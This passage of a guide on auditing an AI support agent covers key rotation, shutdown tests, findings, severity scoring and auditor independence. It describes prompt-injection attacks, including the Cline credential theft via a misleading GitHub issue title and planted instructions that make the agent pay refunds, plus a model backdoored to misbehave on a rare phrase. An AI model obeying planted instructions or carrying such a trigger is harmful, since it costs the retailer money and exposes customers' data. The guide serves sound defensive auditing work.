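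Other guidance differs on where rotation ends. Georgia Technology Authority's *SS-26-001 Automation Cloud Credential Rotation*, a US state standard, says in its advice on Microsoft's Azure cloud that automated rotation must generate a new credential, store it, check that dependent services still work, and disable or revoke the old one. Under that definition, the retailer has completed only part of a rotation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists automated certificate management and the ability to revoke an agent's identity immediately as separate outcomes. Immediate revocation is for emergencies, when a company suspects theft and cannot wait for the next scheduled change.

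The requirement's purpose favours the broader reading. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a blog post, recounts how the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could steal the credentials used to publish Cline, an AI coding tool, just by opening a GitHub report whose title misled the AI model reading it. If someone stole a key from the retailer's agent at a random moment, replacing keys every 30 days would limit the thief to about 15 days of use on average, provided that each old key stopped working when it was replaced. If old keys kept working, the thief could continue using the stolen one after the replacement.

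The narrow reading is still better for the verdict, because the auditor wrote the claim about replacement before running the test, and adding revocation now would fail the retailer on a condition it never saw. The auditor checks whether another AISVS requirement or the retailer's own policy covers the working old key, then records the scheduled replacement as supported and reports the key as a separate weakness. The auditor also has to state in the finding how serious that weakness is. If the retailer's policy had said that staff disable each old key within a day, the test would refute a claim that they do so. An auditor who thinks that rotation includes revocation can put both in the claim from the start.

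### When the test would be unsafe

Some controls are hard to test because the test could cause the harm they are meant to limit. *付録 D* lists an emergency shutdown that has a preset response time and also covers the tools and credentials connected to the model. The retailer might claim that the engineer on duty can stop the agent and all its tools within ten minutes.

The obvious test is to shut down the live agent and time the shutdown. The agent gets about 40 contacts an hour (30,000 a month), so a short outage at night would inconvenience only a few people. The larger risk is that the shutdown interrupts a refund after the money has left the account but before the tool has recorded the payment, in which case the agent might pay again when it restarts. Until somebody has checked whether this can happen, the auditor should use a substitute for the live test.

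| Substitute | Conclusion it can support | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the shutdown procedure | The company has planned a shutdown | Whether it works at all |
| Shutting down a copy with the live settings | The mechanism stopped the agent and its tools in the copy, in the time measured | Whether the live system differs, especially when it is busy |
| A drill on the live system that ends just before the final command | The engineer on duty answered and reached the controls in time | Whether the command would have worked |
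| Records of a real shutdown | The live agent stopped on that date, in the time recorded | Whether anything relevant has changed since |

The copy and the drill are more useful together. If the engineer takes four minutes to reach the controls and the copy takes three to stop, the total is seven minutes. The auditor can also check that the engineer's account has permission to give the command in the live system. The auditor can then conclude that the parts work and should together take less than ten minutes, which is a weaker claim than that the live agent stopped in seven. If the plan called for a live shutdown, the original claim remains undetermined, and the auditor reports the weaker conclusion beside it.

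It may be better still to wait until the company next has to take the agent offline to change the model, and have the auditor watch staff use the emergency procedure then. Staff can stop new refunds first and let those in progress finish, which removes most of the danger. This would also make the test a little easier than a real emergency, so the finding should mention this precaution.

### When the model's supplier refuses access

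The retailer rents its language model, so some of the evidence belongs to a company that the auditor has no power over. The supply-chain controls in *付録 D* include checking signed records for the origin and integrity of a third party's model. For the support agent, the claim would be that the model answering customers is the one the provider released under that name, and that nobody has tampered with it. The auditor asks to see the signing records, and the provider replies that it doesn't show them to any customer.

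How much the refusal counts against the provider depends on when it refuses. If it refuses everyone to protect trade secrets, it would refuse whether or not the model was sound, so the refusal is almost no evidence either way. If it showed the records to customers until last month and stopped after a reported break-in, the auditor has reason to worry.

An independent assessor's report is usually the best substitute. Ross and Pillitteri accept existing assessments of commercial products as evidence, and note that testing organisations can examine a widely used product more thoroughly than each buyer could. The retailer would need a report that covers how the provider handles models, as well as its offices and staff accounts.

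| Substitute | Conclusion it can support | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A report by an independent assessor who checked the signing records | The provider could verify the models in the assessor's sample during the period covered | Models and dates outside the sample; the quality of the assessor's work |
| A signed statement or a term in the contract | The provider has promised that the model is genuine and may be liable if it is not | Whether the promise is true |
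| The model name returned with each reply | The service labels the model as expected | Whether the label is right |
| The retailer's own fixed set of questions, run every night | The model's answers to those questions have not changed noticeably | Where the model came from; changes that the questions do not reveal |

With a suitable report, the auditor might support the claim for the model version and dates the report covers, while stating that the conclusion depends on another assessor. The other three pieces of evidence do not support the claim, even together. An attacker could have altered the model so that it misbehaves only when its input contains one rare phrase, and the nightly questions would probably never include that phrase. Without the report, the auditor cannot determine the model's origin and integrity, and can support only the narrower statement that the provider has given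 a written promise and the retailer watches for changes.

The retailer could also change the system to make the evidence available. If it ran a model whose developer publishes digitally signed files, its engineers could check the signatures themselves. But the retailer would then have to host and protect the model, which is a lot to take on for one requirement.

### When to stop asking

The auditor can stop asking for evidence when what they have meets the criterion for supporting or refuting the claim. The retailer's issue log and access records met it for key replacement, so a second interview would have added nothing. Stopping is harder to justify when the results are encouraging but don't meet the criterion. If the log had covered only 70 of the 90 days and shown no late replacements, there might still have been one in the other 20.

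A remaining doubt may also be too small to matter. Suppose the issue log has a two-day gap in early May. No replacement was due then, and the access records show the same five keys in use before and after, so the missing entries could not show that a replacement was late. Restoring the log from a backup would take an engineer half a day and would not change the finding. Further testing can also wait when the company has already decided what to do. Once the refund tool has accepted one retired key, the engineers have to repair the tool and repeat the test anyway, so they don't need to try the older keys first.

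If no safe and affordable request could settle the claim, the auditor has to claim less in the report. Suppose the outside company that hosts the document store will not release its access records, so nobody can confirm that the agent switched to the new key there. The auditor can narrow the claim to the keys for the four tools and report that part as supported. But the requirement covers all the agent's credentials, so it remains undetermined. Leaving the document store's key out of the report would hide a possible way into customers' tickets.

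The retailer may prefer to claim a lower level, or the auditor can keep Level 2 as the target and state a lower assurance level, but neither change makes the agent safer. The retailer can truthfully claim Level 1 only if the undetermined requirement belongs to Level 2 and the evidence supports everything in Level 1. The auditor can state a lower assurance level, for example by relying on the engineers' account of the document store, only if the report gives this as the basis for its conclusion and also shows the verdict under the original plan.

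## How should a finding record severity and evidence?

The retailer's auditor now has a verdict on key replacement and has also found a retired key that still works. People who were not there will read about both in the audit report. Engineers will need to know what to repair, a customer how much to worry, and next year's auditor where to find the evidence.

### The parts of a finding

GAO builds a finding from four elements. The *criterion* is what should be true according to a law, contract, standard or policy. The *condition* is what the auditor found. The *cause* is the reason for any difference between the two, and the *effect* is the harm the difference has done or could do. For example, the criterion might be that an employee approves every refund above £100, and the condition that a £240 refund went out without approval. The cause might be that the old administration page skips the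 check. The effect is the loss of £240, plus any other money someone could take the same way.

An auditor doesn't always need all four elements. GAO says the condition is enough if the aim is only to establish the current state of something. When the auditor does give a cause, GAO suggests checking that the evidence makes a convincing case that it is the key factor. Leaving the cause blank is better than guessing, because a wrong guess can lead engineers to repair the wrong part.

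GAO's elements are mostly for explaining problems, but a security audit also has to record controls that work and controls that nobody could check. So the auditor adds a verdict on the claim, the level of confidence in that verdict, and the severity of any failure. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists the recommendation as a further element.

The last field is the company's response. GAO's *Examination Engagements* tells auditors to include written comments in full or in summary. If managers comment only in conversation, the auditor writes a summary and lets them check it. If the company disputes a finding, the auditor changes it when the objection is valid and supported by evidence, and otherwise explains in the report why the objection fails. If the company says it has since fixed the problem, the auditor records that in the response field but doesn't change the verdict for the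 day of the test. The auditor has to test the repair before reporting that it works.

OWASP's *Secure Agent Playbook* (2026), a set of procedures for AI agents that carry out security reviews, has a sample finding with a different set of fields. It concerns SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary request. The sample gives the severity, a number from a public catalogue of weakness types, the file and line, the impact, the faulty code, a corrected version and the reviewer's confidence. An engineer could use it to repair the fault within minutes. But because it reports a vulnerability rather than a verdict on a requirement, it has no field for recording that a control works or how the company responded. It also locates the fault at line 42 of a file, and that number will be wrong once someone inserts a line above it, so an audit finding also needs to record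 the version of the code.

### Evidence references

GAO judges audit records by whether an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the audit could understand what the original auditor did, what evidence resulted and where it came from. A record that says only "Logs reviewed" does not meet this standard. An *evidence reference* is an identifier that links a sentence in the finding to the stored item that supports it. The table shows an example entry for the test of the retired key.

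| Field | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | E-36 | "The test" could mean any of several |
| Source | The live refund tool's replies to two status requests | A reader may assume that the replies came from a test copy |
| Collector | An engineer made the requests; the auditor watched and saved the replies | Nobody knows whom to ask, or who could have altered the file |
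| Time | 16 June, 14:05 to 14:12 | The old key might still have been within its permitted one-day overlap |
| Configuration under test | Refund tool version 4.2, with the settings recorded on 12 June | After a repair, nobody can tell which version accepted the key |
| File hash | SHA-256 code, calculated when the auditor saved the file | A later change to the file could go unnoticed |
| Storage place | Read-only audit archive, folder 7 | The file exists but the next auditor can't find it |

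An evidence item has to keep its identifier even if the auditor later rejects the item. If E-36 were reused, old references to it would lead to the wrong file.

GAO lets auditors list the file or case numbers of the records they examined instead of keeping copies. This list is enough when the organisation will keep the records for years. If the retailer deletes its refund logs after six weeks, a June log will be gone by mid-August, so the auditor needs a copy.

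When a probe tests behavior that varies from run to run, the finding needs four more entries: the inputs, the number of runs, the grading rule and the full results. For the 300 planted instructions, the inputs are the instructions and the tickets around them. The number of runs includes any that timed out. The grading rule might be that a test fails if the test payment account shows a refund. The results are all 300 conversations and payment records, including the passes. If the auditor kept only the failures, nobody could later check the passes for failures the grader missed.

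Brundage and colleagues want other auditors with the same access to be able to reproduce an audit's key steps, except for evaluation techniques unique to the auditor. The retailer's auditor can store the planted instructions where the company cannot read them and note this in the reference.

### Citing the requirement

A finding also has to identify the right requirement, so any AISVS identifier it cites should include the version number. OWASP treats an identifier without one as a reference to the latest text.

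The chapter numbering has already changed once. Tessl's *ai-security-verification*, a catalogue entry for one of the playbook's procedures, lists 13 categories, and the tenth is resistance to adversarial attack. In version 1.0, chapter 10 covers the Model Context Protocol and chapter 11 covers adversarial robustness, so two auditors who both write "C10" could be reporting on different subjects.

The full identifier, v1.0-C9.4.3, removes most of the doubt about which requirement a finding cites. OWASP also publishes small corrections without a separate version number, so the auditor should also quote the requirement, which is only one sentence long.

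### Redacting evidence without breaking the trail

Support tickets contain names and addresses, and the agent's settings may contain keys. Blacking these out can make the evidence useless. If every name reads "removed", a reader can't see that the same customer received six refunds. The redacted file also has a different hash from the original, so it looks tampered with.

The auditor can avoid both problems by keeping the original in encrypted storage and giving the redacted copy its own identifier and hash. The auditor also writes a short note to link the two and record what was removed, when and why. In the copy, each customer has the same random label throughout, such as "Customer 14". The list matching labels to names stays with the original. Keys need no redaction if the auditor collected only their identifiers.

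Using a hash of the customer's phone number as a label gives little protection. There are only about a billion possible UK mobile numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and find the match.

Hashes work better for long texts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* describes a log of credential operations that holds hashes of content and never the prompts, the model's outputs or personal data. The log is *hash-chained*, meaning that each entry includes a hash of the one before, so an entry that has been changed no longer matches the hash in the next one. An auditor can use such a log to confirm that a saved document is the one the system handled. But nobody can recover a text from its hash, so a retailer that kept only hashes of its conversations could not find out later which planted instruction had led to a refund.

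Auditors should also state what kind of information the report omits. GAO requires this for confidential and sensitive material, and one sentence is usually enough, such as "This report omits the text of the 300 test instructions, which the auditor intends to reuse."

### Scoring severity with CVSS and AIVSS

"High severity" means different things to different auditors, so many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the incident-response association FIRST maintains. In version 4.0, the auditor answers a fixed set of questions about a weakness and gets a base score from 0 to 10. Some questions are about the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what conditions it depends on, what access rights it needs and whether a user has to take part. The others are about how far a successful attack would expose data, alter it or interrupt a service, in the attacked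 system and others connected to it. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The auditor can then adjust the score for known exploits and the organisation's circumstances.

For the retired key, the attacker can reach the refund tool over a network and needs neither an account nor anyone's help. Under CVSS, an attack is complex if the attacker must first obtain a secret specific to the target, which here means stealing a key. The auditor rates data exposure and false refunds both as low, because a refund above £100 would still need approval. These ratings give a medium score of 6.3.

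Another auditor might rate the damage to the payment records as high, because a thief could request hundreds of £90 refunds. That change moves the score to just over 8. The finding should therefore show the answers next to the score, so a reader can see what the two auditors disagree about.

The same weakness can also matter more to one company than to another. Zeltser, in *Security Assessment Report Template*, advises testers to weigh exposure, compensating controls, the sensitivity of the data and the value of the asset. If the payment provider capped total refunds at £500 a day, the retailer's auditor could reasonably lower the rating, citing the cap.

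CVSS began as a way to score flaws in ordinary software. The security vendor Spektion argues that even version 4.0 does not account for the dynamic nature of AI agents. OWASP has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to fill that gap. Huang (2026) reported version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-year.

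AIVSS starts from the CVSS base score and adds an agentic risk score, which depends on ten traits of the agent. It then takes account of the threat and of any mitigations. An earlier and simpler formula shows the idea. The auditor scored each trait 0, 0.5 or 1 and added them up, then calculated:

AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

Suppose a planted instruction can make the support agent pay a £90 refund. The attacker needs no secret, but the attack does not work every time, and the weakness's CVSS score is also 6.3. If the agent's traits add up to 7.5 and the threat multiplier is 1, the AIVSS score is (6.3 + 7.5) ÷ 2, or 6.9. If the traits add up to 5, the AIVSS score is about 5.7. This is lower than the CVSS score, which would imply that putting an agent in charge of refunds made the weakness less severe.

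In AIVSS version 0.8, OWASP describes the agent's traits as a "force multiplier" on the CVSS score and adds a mitigation factor. Scores from the earlier formula are therefore not comparable with newer ones, and a finding has to give the AIVSS version as well as the score. OWASP also cautions that the trait scores are ordinal. A trait scored 1 is stronger than one scored 0.5, but not necessarily twice as strong. Adding up the ten scores suggests more precision than the judgements support, so a difference between 6.7 and 6.9 means very little.

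AIVSS also adds little for the retired key, because a thief who had it could call the refund tool without going through the agent.

### A failure in 2% of attempts

Suppose six of the 300 planted instructions lead to a refund. The failure rate is 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. It is hard to say how severe that is.

In CVSS, the auditor can record that an attacker may have to try several times. For the refund weakness, this lowers the score from 6.9 to 6.3. But the reduction is the same whether the attack works half the time or once in 5,000 attempts, so the score barely reflects the attack's success rate.

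Multiplying the score by the rate would be worse. A severity of 6.3 times 2% is about 0.1, which would put the weakness at the bottom of any repair list. Yet an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 60% at the low end of the interval and 99% at the high end.

The finding is clearer if it separately lists the harm of one success, the success rate with its interval, and the number of attempts open to an attacker. Readers can then combine them. At a 2% rate, 100 attempts would cost the retailer about £180 on average if each success paid a £90 refund. If each success instead revealed a customer's address, the same attempts would expose about two addresses, which is much more severe.

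### Why confidence needs its own field

Severity is the harm a failure could do, which is separate from how sure the auditor is that the control failed. CVSS 3.1 had an optional measure of confidence in the report of a weakness, but FIRST dropped it from version 4.0. An auditor who uses a 4.0 score has to record confidence somewhere else.

The four illustrative cases below call for different responses.

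| Severity | Confidence | What the auditor has | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent revealed another test customer's address in three repeated tests, and the tool's log confirms it | Switch off address lookups until engineers have repaired the fault |
| High | Low | A former employee says that the old administration page pays refunds of £5,000 without approval, but nobody has yet managed to open the page | Block the page and test the claim at once |
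| Low | High | The mail log shows that one of 59 address-change confirmations went out a day late | Repair it with the next batch of minor faults |
| Low | Low | An engineer thinks that the chat greeting once displayed the name of an internal server | Look for it when someone next edits the greeting |

A combined score would hide the difference. If the auditor multiplied severity out of ten by confidence, the former employee's story might score 8 × 25% = 2, and the late email 2 × 100% = 2. Yet the company could reasonably leave the email for a month, while it should look into the story the same day.

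Confidence can also differ within a single finding. There is very little doubt that the refund tool accepted a retired key for a status request, because the auditor saw it happen. Nobody tried to make a payment with the key, so the finding should present the claim that it would work for a refund as a reasonable inference.

### Rating a control that nobody has shown to work

If the refund logs are missing and the claim about approvals is undetermined, a CVSS score would wrongly suggest that the auditor had found a weakness. But leaving the severity blank or entering zero could make the missing evidence look harmless.

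The auditor can instead record the harm that would follow if the control did not work, and label it as conditional. "Low confidence" is also ambiguous in this case. It could mean that the auditor half suspects a failure, or that the auditor isn't sure the logs are missing. A full sentence avoids the confusion:

> The result is undetermined. The auditor found no sign that the approval step failed, but the logs needed to check it no longer exist. If the step does not work, the harm could be high.

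The auditor should then recommend collecting evidence rather than making a repair. The company should keep its refund logs long enough for the claim to be retested, and the auditor should retest it by a stated date. If several claims are undetermined, the conditional severity shows which to settle first.

GAO also tells auditors to consider whether weak internal controls caused the lack of evidence, and whether that lack could be the basis for a separate finding. If the retailer deleted the refund logs sooner than its policy allows, the auditor can report the early deletion with high confidence.

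### The key-replacement finding, written twice

A hurried auditor might write up the key-replacement case like this:

> Finding 12: Key rotation (C9.4.3). The company has a robust key-rotation process. We reviewed the policy and logs, interviewed staff and found no significant issues. However, an old key still worked, which is a critical risk caused by poor key management. Rating: medium. The company should strengthen its controls and has confirmed that it will.

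Most of this is loosely true, but an engineer couldn't act on it and another auditor couldn't check it. The second version uses the same illustrative facts.

| Field | Finding 12: replacement of the agent's keys |
|---|---|
| Requirement | v1.0-C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." |
| Criterion | The company's policy of 14 March (E-31) requires it to replace every key after 30 days. The auditor decided in advance to ignore delays of less than an hour. |
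| Claim | The company replaced each of the agent's five keys on schedule from 14 March to 12 June. |
| Condition | The complete issue log (E-33) shows all 15 replacements due in that period, none of them late. The scheduler (E-32) has an active job for all five keys. The tools and document store list no other agent keys (E-34), and access records show the agent using each new key within minutes (E-35). |
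| Verdict and confidence | Supported, with high confidence. The conclusion depends on the company's own logs, which the auditor compared with each other but not with an outside source. |
| Separate weakness | On 16 June, after the permitted overlap had ended, the refund tool accepted a retired key for a status request (E-36). |
| Cause | The tool stores each key that it accepts and never checks again whether the key is still active (E-37, the tool's code). |
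| Effect | A thief could keep using a stolen key after the company had replaced it, and could probably request refunds of up to £100 each without approval. |
| Severity | Medium. CVSS 4.0 base score 6.3: AV:N/AC:H/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:L/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N |
| Confidence in the weakness | High that the refund tool accepts a retired key; moderate that it would pay a refund with one, which nobody tried. |
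| Recommendation | Make the tool check a key's status on every request. Then repeat the test with a retired key for each of the four tools and the document store. |
| Company's response | The engineering manager agrees and plans to change the tool by 30 June. The auditor has not tested the change. |
| Limits | Nobody tested retired keys on the other three tools or the document store. The results apply to refund tool version 4.2 and the settings recorded on 12 June. |

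The finding now records the requirement's version and wording, so a later edition of AISVS can't change what the finding is about. It uses the 30-day policy as the criterion because the requirement lets the company set the schedule.

The revised finding gives a count, 15 replacements out of 15, instead of the word "robust". GAO advises against adjectives and adverbs that characterise evidence in a way that implies criticism or an unsupported conclusion, and "robust" implies a favourable conclusion without support. The count follows GAO's advice to relate what the auditor found to the number of cases examined, and it lets readers see that the finding covers the whole period, not a sample.

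The revised finding replaces "Reviewed the policy and logs" with evidence references, each attached to the statement it supports. It leaves out the interview because the engineer's belief that the keys changed every month added nothing to the evidence in the log.

The first version also combined two conclusions. A reader could not tell whether "medium" described the schedule, the old key or some average of the two, especially after the word "critical". In the second version, the schedule has a verdict but needs no severity, since nothing failed. The old key has its own severity and confidence, and another auditor can dispute any answer in the CVSS row.

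"Poor key management" wrongly implied that the staff were at fault. The fault was in a program, and the schedule for replacing keys had worked. The new entry names the mechanism, which an engineer can find in the code. The effect follows because the tool stores copies of keys, which defeats the purpose of replacing them.

The company could have met the recommendation to "strengthen its controls" by rewriting its policy. The new recommendation describes a change to the tool and a test that would show whether the change worked. The response gives a date and makes clear that the company only has a plan so far.

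The second version is several times longer, which would be too long for a finding about a late confirmation email. GAO wants auditors to develop the elements as far as readers need to see why something has to change. A minor finding usually needs only the requirement, condition, verdict and evidence references.

### What the audit report must state

A reader also needs some facts about the audit as a whole. Brundage and colleagues list these facts for audits of frontier developers, and their list suits the retailer's audit with few changes.

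The report should describe the scope, what the auditor excluded, and why, because a reader will interpret "outside the budget" very differently from "the company refused access". GAO requires auditors to disclose denials of access and excessive delays. GAO also wants the report to state what was out of scope if readers might assume a broader audit than took place. The retailer's report should therefore mention that the auditor did not test the staff version of the agent.

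The auditor next states the assurance level, so that readers don't confuse it with AISVS Level 2, and then gives the overall conclusion with any reservations. If one Level 2 requirement is undetermined, the conclusion might read: "The evidence does not yet establish that the support agent meets AISVS 1.0 Level 2, because the auditor could not confirm that employees approved refunds above £100 before April." The auditor explains the reasoning behind each conclusion, says when the conclusion will lapse, and recommends how to fix any problems. Where samples were important, GAO also asks for the sample design, the reason for choosing it, and whether the results apply to the unexamined records.

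Brundage and colleagues also want detailed documentation of the analysis, unless it would compromise the audit or confidential information. They would give the full report to the board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. Other staff could get a lightly redacted copy. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. They suggest arbitration for disputes about what to redact.

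Most customers of a household-appliance retailer will see only the summary, if they see anything. The summary can leave out the CVSS answers and the name of the engineer who ran the test. But the auditor should refuse to attest to a summary that states that the company replaces the agent's keys on schedule but leaves out that the refund tool still accepted an old key.

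## How reliable is the auditor's judgement, and who checks it?

Another auditor could use the finding on key replacement to locate the logs, but might draw a different conclusion from them. One auditor might accept 15 on-time replacements in 90 days, while another might insist on a year of records. A customer can't rely much on a verdict that depends on which auditor the retailer hired.

### Would a second auditor agree?

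One way to test an auditor's judgement is to give two assessors the same evidence and compare their verdicts. Bhaladhare (2026) did this in a University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. The thesis is mainly about an AI tool that scores audit evidence, and it uses two human assessors for comparison. One was a graduate student who had carried out security audits in academic research, and the other was an industry professional with compliance audit experience.

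Bhaladhare invented three organisations, each with one AI system: a public HR chatbot, an internal help-desk assistant and a bank's financial adviser. The assessors read the documents each organisation might submit for 30 controls and scored each control from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means no control and no evidence of one. Formal documents can be enough for a 3, a 4 also requires measurements, and a 5 requires data showing improvement over several periods.

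The assessors gave the same score to 65 of the 90 controls (72%) and differed by more than one point on only two. Real audits might produce less agreement. Both assessors had seen the score range that Bhaladhare expected for each control, and both knew her. The evidence was also unusually tidy. In the help-desk case, for example, each document had exactly one gap.

Some agreement would also occur by chance, because most of the bank's scores were 4s. The industry assessor gave the bank's controls six 3s, 22 4s and two 5s, and the student gave them eight 3s, 16 4s and six 5s. If each had assigned those scores at random, they would have agreed on about 46% of the controls.

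*Cohen's kappa* is a common correction for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two assessors agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Suppose, for illustration, that two auditors each judge the same 50 claims about the support agent, each finds 45 of them supported, and they agree on 46. Their agreement is 92%, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only about 0.56. The retailer should ask which claims they disagreed about, since those may include the few that matter most.

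Overall scores can hide disagreements too. The two assessors' averages for the bank were 3.87 and 3.93, but one gave its control on third-party software a 5 and the other gave it a 3. Under the scoring guide, the bank was expected to supply a diagram of the system, but it had supplied a thorough written description. The assessors disagreed about whether the format mattered, which a sentence in the audit plan could have settled.

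### A language model as assessor

In Bhaladhare's tool, fixed rules select the controls that apply to a system. A language model then reads the uploaded evidence and suggests a score with reasons, and a human operator accepts or changes the score. The tool doesn't test anything itself.

The tool came within half a point of the two human assessors' average on 73 of the 90 controls, or 81%. That is higher than the 72% agreement between the humans, but the tool's test was easier. If one human gave a 3 and the other a 4, either score from the tool counted as agreement. For the bank's third-party software, a 4 would have counted even though neither human gave it. The humans were within one point of each other on 88 of the 90 controls.

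The 81% is also uncertain because the thesis gives inconsistent figures. It reports overall scores of 23%, 33% and 71% for the three systems, but the tool's average scores per control work out at 16%, 44% and 81%. In one passage the tool gives every control at the bank a 4 or a 5, and in another it gives two of them a 1. Both sets of overall scores put the three systems in the same order, so the tool could probably distinguish a weak set of documents from a strong one.

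Its mistakes and disagreements are more useful to an auditor than the average.

| Evidence | Tool's score | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff said that the HR chatbot had privacy controls and adversarial testing, but supplied no documents | 1 for each control | Both assessors gave each control a 3 |
| The help desk's privacy control came with the wrong type of document | 3 | Both assessors gave a 2 |
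| The tool could not read three Word files | 2 at most | A later review gave 3, 3 and 4 |
| The operator did not upload existing evidence for three of the HR chatbot's controls | 0 for each control | The low scores reflected the missing uploads |

The first row shows why agreement with humans is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Bhaladhare treats the tool's strictness as a calibration gap because experienced assessors gave credit for specific and plausible statements. But the tool was closer to the right answer under the PCAOB's rule against relying only on what staff say. The expected ranges may also have influenced the assessors.

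The last two rows show the effect of having no "undetermined" verdict. An unreadable file or a forgotten upload lowered the score as if the control were weak, though neither is evidence about the control. Bhaladhare adds that companies may choose not to upload incident reports or red-team findings, because the tool sends them to an outside AI provider. The retailer could let a human auditor read such a report on its premises and record what it contains.

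A language model can also invent facts and references. Bhaladhare found no invented references to standards in the 90 assessments. If the assessments were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 3.3%. But the tool's control library already contained the references, so the model had little opportunity to invent one. The result does not show how often a model might report a signature that isn't on the policy or a date that isn't in the log. An auditor who uses such a tool has to open the file and check each fact that supports a verdict.

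Adding a human reviewer may help less than it seems to. The operator, who saw the tool's scores, changed only two of the 90, both because of unreadable files. The two assessors, who scored without seeing the tool's scores, differed from it on 17. In the help-desk case the operator changed nothing, although the assessors had independently matched each other and differed from the tool on eight controls. The operator may have agreed with the tool, but people also tend to accept an answer already in front of them. A reviewer should therefore write down a verdict before looking at the tool's.

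The Cloud Security Alliance similarly uses a language model in Valid-AI-ted, which scores the security self-assessments that companies submit to its public registry. As with any self-assessment, a high score does not show that the answers are true. A model that read only the retailer's detailed, confident but mistaken account of its refund limit could not find the mistake.

The score also depends on the scoring instructions. Bhaladhare changed them before the main evaluation because the model had not scored a red-team report and a file of monitoring data as she expected. She recommends recording versions so that users can tell whether a score changed because the company improved or because the instructions changed. The retailer's auditor would record the model and instructions in the same way as the configuration under test.

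### Second reviewers and repeat audits

The easiest way to check a human auditor is to have a colleague read the evidence without seeing the auditor's verdicts. For the support agent, the colleague might judge the five claims whose failure would do the most harm and another five chosen at random. When the two disagree, they first need to find out whether they read the claim differently, relied on different evidence, or weighed the same evidence differently, and they should not simply average their views.

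A reviewer who sees only the file can't find what the first auditor failed to collect. If nobody tried a refund through the old administration page, the auditor and the reviewer could wrongly agree that the £100 limit covers every route. Finding this error takes *re-performance*, in which someone else repeats the work. They would use the kind of documentation that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep.

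Repeating the whole audit would roughly double its cost, so the retailer might pay a second team to spend a few days just attacking the agent with planted instructions. If that team gets a refund after the first team tried for a week and failed, the first team's failure probably had more to do with its skill than with the filter. Both teams have to test the same configuration, or a change to the filter could explain the difference.

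*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that changing auditors can reduce familiarity bias (the tendency to trust people and systems one knows well) and the risk that a developer gains too much influence over its evaluator. But a new auditor has to learn how the system works and may miss something the old one would have recognised. The retailer could change the lead auditor every few years and keep one other member of the team. Brundage and colleagues also suggest making the lead auditor sign the findings, and cite evidence from financial auditing that this improves results.

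### The company pays and chooses

None of these checks removes a more basic conflict of interest, which is that the retailer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. A second reviewer from that firm has the same interest in keeping the client. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The bias can be unconscious, and it can easily affect an auditor's judgement when evidence falls slightly short of a criterion.

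Evaluators of the most capable models depend on developers for access as well as money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who publishes a damaging report may be denied access to the developer's next model.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This could give evaluators much better evidence. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports existing tensions over publishing the findings, and says that limited time and information raise doubts about the quality of the methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*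 adds that evaluators could become less independent if the developer has too much control over their access, notes or records.

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard, AEF-1, that addresses some of these problems. Evaluation organisations including METR, RAND and Transluce founded the forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. They also draw on the standard in saying that payment should not depend on the result and that auditors should be free to choose their methods. Several of them work for the forum's founding members, so they are not assessing the standard as outsiders. The provisions they describe protect an evaluator's freedom to reach an unwelcome verdict but do not specify how much evidence the verdict needs.

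Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company, audit firms should keep audits separate from consulting, and people who move between a company and its auditor should wait before working on that company's audits. A firm should also avoid depending too much on one client. Other industries often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees, but this may be too strict for frontier AI because there are so few possible clients. An auditor of ordinary businesses such as the retailer would find it much easier to stay below 15%.

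A fee that does not depend on the verdict still leaves the auditor hoping for more work. Brundage and colleagues therefore list other ways to pay for audits, each of which has problems of its own:

| Who pays | Why it could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer | It loses money if the auditor understates a risk that the policy covers | It may take little interest in harm that the policy excludes |
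| Business customers | They need to know whether the product is safe to use | Each may wait for another to pay |
| A regulator, from a common fund | The company cannot reward a favourable auditor with more work | The regulator needs enough expertise to choose well |
| The whole industry, through a levy | No single company controls the fee | An industry body may favour its members |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a version of the last model, in which frontier AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of those companies, would provide the initial funding. This would weaken the link between one developer and its evaluator, but the companies would still collectively pay for their own scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well any of the alternatives works,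 and they do not recommend one.

A paid audit can still be useful despite this objection. An auditor's reputation is worth more than one fee, and a finding with traceable evidence is harder to distort than a general statement of confidence. For a small audit, the retailer could let its insurer or largest customer choose the auditor from three qualified firms. It could also sign a fixed three-year contract, so that the auditor would not lose the second year's work by reporting an unfavourable finding in the first.

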